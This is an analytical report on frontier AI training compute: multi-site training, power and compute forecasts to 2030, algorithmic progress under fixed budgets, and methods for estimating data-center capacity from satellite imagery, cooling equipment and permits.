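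If the method worked at full scale, it would remove the weakest point of the 23-site design. If the critical batch size were only 63 million tokens, a batch would take 0.27 seconds. Sending a twenty-fourth of the gradient in the background during each batch would then need about 180 Tbps, less than half the bandwidth Microsoft reports for its network. The 24 ms of latency would hardly matter, since the sites wouldn't stop to wait for the signal.

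### Why companies still prefer one campus

Every long-distance link adds a possible point of failure. Li and colleagues found that Meta's connections between regions lose data packets more than 20 times as often as those inside a building. The developer also needs more complicated software to save the model's progress and schedule the work. Laying fiber through several states requires permits from each state, and every new site has its own local rules and shortage of electricians.

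Spreading chips across sites can also make a run more reliable, if the groups of chips don't wait for each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year. The chips did useful work 40% of the time as a single cluster that could drop its broken parts and continue, and 86% of the time when divided into 16 independent groups. The simulated failures were almost six times as frequent as those Meta recorded during its Llama 3.1 run. At Meta's rate, a single cluster would probably do useful work 70–80% of the time, so the advantage would be smaller. A company could also get the same benefit without long-distance fiber by dividing one campus into independent groups.

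The best argument for a single campus is that it leaves the developer free to change methods. A single building can use any method that works between distant sites, as well as many that would be far too slow between them. Meta's tests show that the faster method can depend on the model. Li and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a run between groups of GPUs connected at a sixteenth of full bandwidth. For a small model that used all its parameters for every token, data parallelism between the groups was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism. For a model with 128 "experts" (parts that specialize in different kinds of text, only a few of which are active at a time), pipeline parallelism was 49% faster.

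In a mixture-of-experts model, data parallelism has to exchange the gradients of all the experts, while pipeline parallelism passes on only the intermediate results for the text being processed. A company that designs its network for one kind of model could find it poorly suited to the next.

### Why they may spread out anyway

Power is the main reason to split a training run across several sites. Long grid queues make several medium-sized connections easier to get than one very large one. Utilities may also prefer smaller contracts in different regions, because if an AI company goes bankrupt or demand falls, it is easier to find another customer for 300 MW than for 5 GW. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6–7 GW over long distances, so a single 10 GW campus would need major new lines or its own power plants.

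Colossus 2 has 550,000 GPUs by Elon Musk's count, so the limit for one site is higher than Li and colleagues claim when they write that power keeps any one location from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs that train in step. Epoch AI expects companies to enlarge single sites for as long as they can get the power, and to combine sites once they want more than about 10 GW. The largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking have around 2 GW of IT power, so a company that needed 10 GW by 2028 would probably have to combine several.

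### What one site's power figure limits

The power limit for a training run is the combined power of all the sites the developer could connect, including rented ones, rather than the power of a single campus. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a single US campus could have 1–5 GW by 2030, while one company could gather 2–45 GW for a run across several regions, with a central estimate of 8 GW. Epoch reached that estimate by assuming that the country would have 30 GW of AI data centers, that the largest company would have a third of this capacity, and that it would put 80% of its share into one run.

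With the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, its Abilene site could perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and all its sites together about 9×10^27, or seven times as much. OpenAI couldn't have used all of that to pretrain one model, because it needs many of its chips to serve users and run experiments, and some of its sites probably lack fast enough links. But reinforcement learning needs much less bandwidth than pretraining, and methods like DiLoCo could reduce bandwidth needs further. Someone who doesn't know which sites have fast links should therefore treat the larger figure as the upper limit. A government that checks each site separately could miss a run spread over several.

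## Projecting what a fixed budget can train in later years

The ceilings calculated so far apply to today's chips. To project a ceiling several years ahead, an analyst has to know whether the owner has a fixed stock of chips or a fixed supply of power.

One gigawatt runs 370,000 GB200 GPUs today. If the owner keeps the same chips, they will still perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days five years from now, unless the owner raises utilization or trains for longer. EPRI found no clear trend in utilization over time, and raising it from 30% to 40% would add only a third. A 330-day run, the best length for a fixed cluster if methods improve threefold a year, would perform 3.3 times as much computation as a 100-day run. Together, the two changes would give a one-time increase to about 4.4 times the original amount.

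With a fixed supply of power, the ceiling rises for as long as the owner can replace its chips with more efficient ones.

### How fast each quantity grows

| Quantity | Growth per year | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency (FLOP/s per watt) | 26% | 47 GPUs used for machine learning, 2010–2023 (EPRI) |
| Chip efficiency, leading AI chips | 40% | nine widely used chips since 2019 (EPRI) |
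| Efficiency of whole supercomputers | 34% | the ten fastest at each time, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) |
| Length of training runs | 26–50% | notable models since 2010 (low), the ten largest since 2018 (high) (EPRI) |
| Training compute of the largest models | 4.2 times | since 2018 (EPRI) |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times | since 2020 (Epoch AI) |
| Power for the largest runs | 2.2 times | since 2018 (EPRI) |

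The 26% figure for chip efficiency is statistically firmer because it uses more chips, but the 40% figure covers the chips that AI companies buy in bulk. Recent products have improved at different rates. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU is 67% more efficient than a chip only 13 months older. At the largest data centers, the doubling times of H100-equivalents and megawatts imply that capacity per megawatt grows about 43% a year, which suggests a rate near the top of the range.

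Efficiency will probably keep improving for at least the next five years. Computers became about 55% more efficient each year until 2000 and have improved by about 30% a year since, a trend called Koomey's law. EPRI cites an estimate that processors of the present type could still become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Even a 50-fold gain would take 15 years at 30% a year. Better cooling and power conversion would help much less, since even a perfect PUE of 1 would save Google only about 9% of its power.

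Run length will reach a limit much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about 8.6 months makes no economic sense, with a range of 6 to 14 months, and that the largest runs will get there around 2027. The estimate counts better hardware as well as better methods among the gains from starting later, and the best length in years is

T = 1 ÷ ln(g)

where g is the yearly improvement in methods multiplied by the yearly improvement in hardware. Epoch AI uses 3 for methods and 1.35 for hardware, which gives 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the best length falls to less than six months.

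### The forecast for 2030

A run's power needs rise with its compute and fall as chips get more efficient and runs get longer:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

With the historical rates, this gives 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3 times a year, close to the 2.2 that EPRI measured. For the years to 2030, EPRI assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2 times a year, while duration would grow only 10–20% and efficiency 33–52%. The 33% is the average of 26% and 40%, and the 52% adds a gradual switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. With middle values, power grows 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6 times a year. A simulation that drew the three rates at random from their ranges gave 2.2 to 2.9 times in the middle 80% of cases.

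Over five years, annual growth of 2.2 times compounds to a factor of 52, and growth of 2.9 times to a factor of 205. EPRI concludes that the largest run will need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. Its text gives a starting point of around 100 MW in early 2025, but the 4–16 GW range matches the 80 MW on its trend line for that date. Grok 3, the actual record holder, needed about 150 MW, and starting from there would give 8–31 GW in 2030.

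The upper half of EPRI's range looks hard to reach. EPRI expects the United States to have somewhat more than 50 GW of AI data centers in 2030. If one training run got about a quarter of that, the share Epoch AI assumed in 2024, it could use about 13 GW. EPRI also didn't model whether anyone could supply the power.

Another weakness of the formula is that its inputs affect one another. Epoch AI notes that developers who can't lengthen their runs might accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters. If power is scarce, a more efficient chip will also lead to larger runs rather than lower power use.

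Epoch AI had reached a similar figure in 2024 with a different method. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW, and projected a 2030 run of 2×10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times as large. It assumed that chips would be four times as efficient, that 8-bit training would double that efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. The 2030 run would then need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW.

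### What companies have built since

Companies have built sites fast enough to meet the forecast EPRI published in August 2025, but no company is known to have used a whole site for a single run. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each already have around 1 GW of IT power, which EPRI expected one run to need by 2028. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.1 million in July. At the site's earlier ratio of 1,180 per megawatt, that would take about 1,270 MW of IT power, which supports the higher of Epoch AI's two power figures for the site, 1,246 MW.

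GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs needed about 270 MW of facility power, near the bottom of the 260–400 MW that EPRI's growth rates imply for mid-2026. Its compute was further behind the trend. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4×10^26 FLOP, and Astra, released 19 months later, took about 10^27. That is a 2.5-fold increase, while growth of 4.2 times a year would have produced a nearly tenfold one. The rate of 5 times a year since 2020 is an average over six years and the five largest models at each time, so it does not show the recent slowdown. Companies may also have done larger runs without announcing them.

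The next record could return to the trend. If OpenAI trains its next model on 400,000 GPUs, as Jensen Huang expects, it will need about 1.1 GW, more than the 390–670 MW that EPRI's rates imply for early 2027.

Chip supply could later slow the growth of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, about half as fast as training compute. The largest runs can outgrow chip supply for a while by using a larger share of a company's chips. Astra used at most 14% of OpenAI's chips. If OpenAI's supply of chips grew 2.5 times a year, and its runs grew at the historical rate and lasted 15% longer each year, one run would need all of the company's chips within about four or five years.

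### One gigawatt for five years

Suppose that a site has 1 GW of facility power and gets no more for five years, whether because the grid is full or because a legal freeze forbids expansion. At the start, it can perform 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If the owner has the newest chips at the end of the five years, the gain is

1.26^5 ≈ 3.2 at 26% a year

1.40^5 ≈ 5.4 at 40% a year

The owner could also lengthen its runs by 10–20% a year, to between 161 and 249 days.

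| What the owner does | Gain after five years | FLOP in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same chips, 100-day runs | none | 5×10^27 |
| Keeps the same chips, lengthens runs | 1.6–2.5 times | 0.8–1.2×10^28 |
| Replaces chips, 100-day runs | 3.2–5.4 times | 1.6–2.7×10^28 |
| Replaces chips, lengthens runs | 5–13 times | 2.6–6.7×10^28 |

At the historical rate of 4.2 times a year, the largest runs would grow about 1,300-fold over the same five years. Replacing the chips gives the owner as much growth in that time as the industry has usually gained in 10 to 14 months. If the owner also trained for longer, the gain would equal 14 to 22 months of industry growth.

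The 13-fold gain is probably too high. It requires 249-day runs, which make sense only if methods improve about threefold a year. If they improve sixfold a year, the best run length is about 175 days, and the gain is closer to ninefold.

EPRI's 52% efficiency growth rate would give an eightfold gain from new chips alone, but it includes the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. The starting figure of 5×10^27 FLOP already assumes 8-bit training, so using the 52% rate here would count the switch twice. The rate suits a site that still trains in 16-bit.

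The gain also comes in steps, because Nvidia has lately introduced a new generation about every two years. An owner whose chips are two years behind the newest would have 37–49% less compute than the table shows. Replacing all the chips would cost around $15 billion per gigawatt each time, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $150 billion for the racks of a 10 GW cluster. EPRI expects the cost per megawatt to stay roughly constant, because chips improve at similar rates per watt and per dollar. The owner may also have to rearrange the building's power supply and cooling, since racks of Nvidia's next generation could draw about two thirds more power than GB200 racks.

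### Better methods for the same FLOP

Developers also learn to train better models with the same compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. They measure it by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. AI models from different years are hard to compare because developers stop using a test once most models do well on it, so Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests. It places every AI model's capability and every test's difficulty on one scale, on which an AI model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability.

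They then had to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. For this they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the models differ in size but share the same methods and data, so differences in capability come from compute. The relationship is

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

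e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold savings a year, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much.

Other estimates are similarly scattered. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from the price of running a model at a given level of performance, which falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and using only open models to remove the effect of competition, it found algorithmic progress of about 3× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that reviews this research, gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. That guess includes the later stages of training,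 which most other estimates largely leave out.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. It tracked the models that reached each level of capability with less compute than any before them, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Later models could match those two with much less compute even if methods had not improved that fast. The estimate may still be right for how quickly other developers can catch up with a record model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve.

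Five-year projections depend heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. An efficiency gain of 3 times a year compounds to 243 times over five years, while 10 times a year compounds to 100,000. Even at 3 times a year, a model that now needs a 1 GW site for 100 days would in five years need about 4 MW for the same period with today's chips, or about 1 MW with the chips of that time. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year, warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

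### Whether better methods need more compute

These estimates come from a period when training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Some of the measured progress may have depended on that growth, in which case progress would be slower under a fixed budget.

Some algorithmic improvements save more compute in larger training runs, and a developer that can't increase its compute can't get more of that benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence for this from small training experiments. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6 times less compute than the older LSTM design for the same result in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3×10^16. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023 in the paper's dataset, the advantage was 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text gave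 another 3.7 times, and everything else together gave 2.6. The first two improvements, whose benefit grows with the size of the run, therefore account for about 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, though, since none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP.

Some of the progress may also come from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter article gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used for the larger model. Distillation helps a developer catch up with less compute, but it doesn't take the developer past the best existing model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so distillation can't explain much of their sixfold rate.

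The main dispute is whether limiting the compute available for experiments would slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the compute behind each of a set of past innovations. Capping compute at either the total used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s (a single server) would have ruled out only about half of them. The paper concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

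That count treats every innovation as equally important, but the ones that matter most to large models may be impossible to test on small ones. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Reasoning training would probably have seemed useless on a model the size of GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems did much of the research. If research needs both capable models and experiments, a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress however capable the models become. The AI systems doing the research would also need chips, which would come out of the same fixed budget.

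DeepSeek-V3 shows how far better methods alone can reduce the compute needed for training. Both it and Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, but according to EPRI, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama on standard tests with about a tenth of the training compute, and needed around 3 MW of power.

Recent progress at the largest companies is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The largest training runs grew slowly for much of that time, which suggests capability can improve quickly without much larger runs. But OpenAI's stock of chips more than tripled in about a year, and most of the compute it uses for research goes to experiments, so the gains also fit the view that progress needs ever more compute.

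At a site as large as 1 GW, a shortage of compute for experiments probably wouldn't matter for several years. A trial a tenth the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run takes 10^26 FLOP, so the site could run about 50 of them in 100 days. It would lack the compute only for trials much larger than today's biggest runs. A budget of a few megawatts would limit research much sooner.

### What a fixed budget slows and what it leaves free

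Computing speed stays constant with a fixed stock of chips but can grow 26–40% a year with a fixed supply of power. The FLOP in a run can grow somewhat faster than computing speed for a few years if runs get longer. Methods and data can still improve, though perhaps more slowly.

The effect on capability depends on whether methods improve at the same rate whatever the compute, which is disputed. If they do, Ho and colleagues' formula gives a yearly gain of 0.168 × ln(4.2) + 0.297, or about 0.54 units, when compute grows 4.2-fold each year. This is close to the 0.55 they observed. With no growth in compute, capability still rises by 0.30 units a year.

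*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a much stronger link between compute and capability, which it measures by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. In its model, capability growth is proportional to compute growth, so capability stops growing if compute does. The table applies both models to a single developer's training compute, with efficiency growth of 33% a year. This is a rough use of the second model, which was built around OpenAI's total compute.

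| Budget | Growth in training compute per year | Pace of progress if methods improve regardless | Pace if progress follows compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.2 times | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed power, runs 15% longer each year | 1.53 times | 68% | 30% |
| Fixed power, constant run length | 1.33 times | 64% | 20% |
| Fixed chips, constant run length | none | 55% | 0% |

The true figure probably lies between the last two columns, since some innovations need large experiments and many don't. Holding chips fixed instead of power changes the projection less than switching between the two models does.

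The projection also depends on whether the limit applies to one developer or to all of them. If only one developer has a fixed budget, it can adopt methods that rivals discover with larger clusters, and it may be able to distill their models. If every developer had a fixed budget, none could learn from rivals with larger clusters, and progress would probably be closer to the last column.

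## Estimating a site's capacity from public evidence

The calculations so far start from a known number of megawatts or chips, but owners often publish neither, or give figures for a site they haven't finished, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI documents its method for doing this in detail. An analyst finds the site, dates its construction from satellite images, measures its cooling equipment, reads its permits, works out which chips are probably inside, and then checks whether the results agree.

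### Finding the site and dating the work

News reports and company announcements often give only a data center's county or city. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county in Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

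From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, except for the cooling units, backup generators and substation around it. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These signs vary by country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations are often indoors.

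The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most places every few days, and the images are free. Each pixel is ten meters across, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs. Recognizing the equipment requires commercial images with pixels of 50 cm or less, and counting the small fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 cm. Commercial images cost from $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and nobody takes them on a regular schedule.

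Construction follows a fairly fixed order: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls, then cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which leaves time to fit out the interior and install racks. It assumes a later start if the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then.

It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. Analysts look for clues such as neat rows of parked cars where there used to be construction vehicles. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI found colored smears over some of the cooling fans. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a colored smear. Epoch AI also saw water vapor above the cooling towers of one building and none above another, where a crane was still at work. Drones with thermal cameras give better evidence.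 SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, reported in its newsletter *Vulcan Weekly Research* that it had used them to confirm that the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene were running.

### Measuring the cooling

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a building can't use much more power than its cooling equipment can remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from features visible in a photo: its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. The rest is arithmetic:

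IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the water flow through the towers, 144,480 gallons per minute, which allows a check. By industry convention, one "cooling tower ton" is 3 gallons per minute and removes 4,396 watts of heat:

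144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this agreement confirms only that the model can predict a tower's nominal capacity from its fans. Converting 210.5 MW of cooling into IT power would give 175–210 MW, depending on the overhead, yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run its towers well below their nominal capacity. If the 79 MW is right, an analyst who relied on the cooling alone would have estimated more than twice the building's actual IT power.

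Mistaking the type of cooling can cause an even larger error. A cooling tower evaporates water, so each fan removes far more heat than a fan that only blows air over hot pipes. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the large fans of air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water, for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, so the original estimate was 3.5 to 4 times too high. The building's floor area was enough to show that 1.5 GW was unrealistic, and this check is easy to repeat at other sites.

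Estimating a site's capacity from its cooling equipment fails when that equipment isn't visible. Amazon's standard buildings draw in outside air and have no obvious external fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. To estimate the capacity of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch AI has to rely on roofs, generators, permits and third-party reports. Epoch expects such buildings to become less common as racks use more power.

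### What permits add

Data centers in the United States normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists each generator's capacity. Operators often install enough backup to cover the site's peak load, so the total capacity gives another estimate of facility power. This estimate is less reliable for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup than their peak load. Permit applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

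Permits describe plans, so they give information much earlier than photos of equipment can. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the power of the campus's next 14 buildings from a permit filed in May 2026, nearly two years before Epoch AI expects them to open.

However, the owner may build something different from what the permit describes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but aerial photos from April 2025 showed 35, so an estimate based on the permit would have missed 20. After public complaints, xAI removed the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within the 15 it was then allowed.

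Utility disclosures can also fill gaps in the evidence. The Memphis utility had published the capacities of two substations at Colossus 1, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third was about the same size as the larger one, which suggested that it could also supply around 150 MW. The utility later said that xAI would receive another 150 MW through a new substation.

### Working out which chips are inside

When an analyst knows the number and type of chips at a site, adding up the power they need gives a better estimate of IT power than working from the cooling. Usually the chips are unknown, so the analyst has to start from the power and guess which chips the building holds. Epoch AI then assumes that the site holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before the building opened. That means Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of sixth-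 and seventh-generation TPUs for a Google site that opened in early 2026.

This can become circular, because some of Epoch AI's figures for the chips each company owns come from its own data center estimates. Epoch AI says it uses only the figures that are independent of those estimates.

The choice of chip can matter far more than an error in the power. Epoch AI gives all five existing and expected buildings at Omaha the same 79 MW:

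| Omaha building | Operating from | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first with the same power. Google could also replace the chips in the first building without any change visible in satellite images.

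### Comparing the results at Abilene

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings of the same capacity, so the site's total can be estimated by multiplying one building's power by eight. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, some reported directly and others it calculated from cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, well below the range's midpoint of 165 MW. Eight buildings at 147 MW come to 1,176 MW, in line with the 1.2 GW planned for the site.

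Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power at 103 MW per building, or 824 MW in total. The chip count supports this. Crusoe, the company building the campus, disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs per building, which need about 104 MW at 2.09 kW each. In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Crusoe had already reported the 103 MW figure and both companies were probably quoting the same design.

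The opening dates were much harder to estimate than the power. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) said that four buildings were running, with 0.6 GW of facility power. The third and fourth had looked complete in a satellite image from March, though few cars were parked outside. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which meant only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it halved its estimate and moved the opening of the third and fourth buildings to late May. That date may also have been too early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), citing a press release from Crusoe, reports that they were still not online in June.

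The last two buildings in the 824 MW total are also less certain than the others. Epoch AI counts them as operating from November 1, but Oracle hasn't given a date. Epoch AI based its estimate on Building 3, because Building 8 looked in March as Building 3 had the previous September. Building 3 was thought to have opened seven months after that September, in April, but Epoch AI now dates its opening to late May, a gap of eight months. The same reasoning would put Building 8's opening in late November, or later if Cleanview is right. So 618 MW is confirmed and the other 206 MW is a reasonable guess.

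### How accurate the estimates are

About 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The figures for the cooling model look better. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI had the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those reference cases after finding larger errors at first, so estimates for a new site could easily be worse. Product specifications also suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

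Colossus 2 is a useful test because its owner later published its own figures. SpaceXAI's stock market filing describes expansions totaling about 830 MW of server power by June 2026, or 946 MW with other IT equipment. Epoch AI calculated that the site could support about 850 MW of IT power based on its cooling equipment, or about 900 MW based on its turbines. These estimates are 10% and 5% below the 946 MW total.

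Errors at separate sites partly cancel when added together, but errors in shared assumptions, such as the 14% for other IT equipment, don't. Missing sites are a bigger problem for totals. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30–79%), up from the 15% that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported in November 2025. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and misses many small ones. It therefore covers the largest new sites in the United States well, but it is a poor guide to the total capacity a company or country owns.

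Since late 2024, satellite images have proved more useful for estimating a site's power capacity than skeptics expected, but analysts still have to infer the number and type of chips from other sources. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who doubted that the images were much use for tracking compute, wrote in late 2024 that chip numbers, chip types and power consumption are hard to extract from them. Power consumption is not the same as capacity.

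### What the estimate says about training

The peak speed of the chips at Abilene, if all eight buildings are running, is about 2×10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. In 100 days at 30% utilization, they would perform

2.02×10^21 × 0.30 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 5.2×10^27 FLOP

An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of about 3.7 to 7.3×10^27 FLOP. That range is probably too wide for this site, because Crusoe disclosed the number of chips. Counting only the six confirmed buildings gives 3.9×10^27 FLOP. Utilization is the larger uncertainty. Even with an exact power figure, the 17–55% utilization that Epoch AI found among notable models would give a range of 3.0 to 9.6×10^27 FLOP.

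All of these are upper bounds on what the site could train alone in 100 days. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra at the site used about a fifth of the central figure.

Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the site's capacity, according to Epoch AI. The switch didn't require any physical changes to the site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor now share Colossus 2, but how they divide the chips isn't public. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but calls this speculative.

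A building's purpose can be just as unclear. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1 GW of computing capacity, of which only about 500 MW is for AI. Epoch AI cut its estimate for the completed Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert told it that it had counted six buildings that weren't part of the AI cluster. Even at a dedicated AI site, nobody can tell from above whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

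Images also don't show whether a site is linked to others. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. The fiber between distant sites is underground, so analysts learn about it mainly when a company announces it, as Microsoft did for its Fairwater sites.

### How early construction gives warning

Work on a site becomes visible months or years before the first chips start running. The table uses Epoch AI's dates.

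| Site | First visible work | First chips running | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 |
| Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 |
| Google Omaha | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 |

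xAI was faster partly because it started with existing buildings at both Memphis sites. Colossus 1 was a former Electrolux factory, and the first visible change there was a new road. The site held 25,000 H100s four months later and 100,000 three weeks after that. Reaching a gigawatt of facility power takes longer, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

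Training a model then takes several more months. xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1 and released it ten months after work on the site began. For Abilene and GPT-6 Astra, the gap was 27 months.

Cleared land is weak evidence of how much power a site will have. At Colossus 2, the cooling units for the first 200 MW were in place only about six weeks before the chips were running. Permits provide some of the missing evidence earlier. According to Cleanview, Crusoe applied for a permit for Abilene's gas plant in January 2025, eight months before the first buildings opened. Analysts can therefore usually tell early that a site is planned, but can reliably estimate its capacity in megawatts only late in construction.

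### Whether the forecasts came true

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. Its later estimates can be compared with those forecasts, assuming a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | reached it around March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | reached it between April and June |
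| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | about 760–890 MW in July |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | about 810–950 MW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | reached it around November, by estimate |

All five forecasts of when a site would reach 1 GW were too early. Three sites reached it about two to four months late, while Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus fell short. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 636 MW of IT power, which is less than 1 GW of facility power at any likely PUE. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus comes from buildings that Epoch AI removed from its count. Still, the five sites in the forecasts are the five that Epoch AI now ranks largest by IT power. Colossus 2 was also forecast to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it had about 1.5 million by late November.

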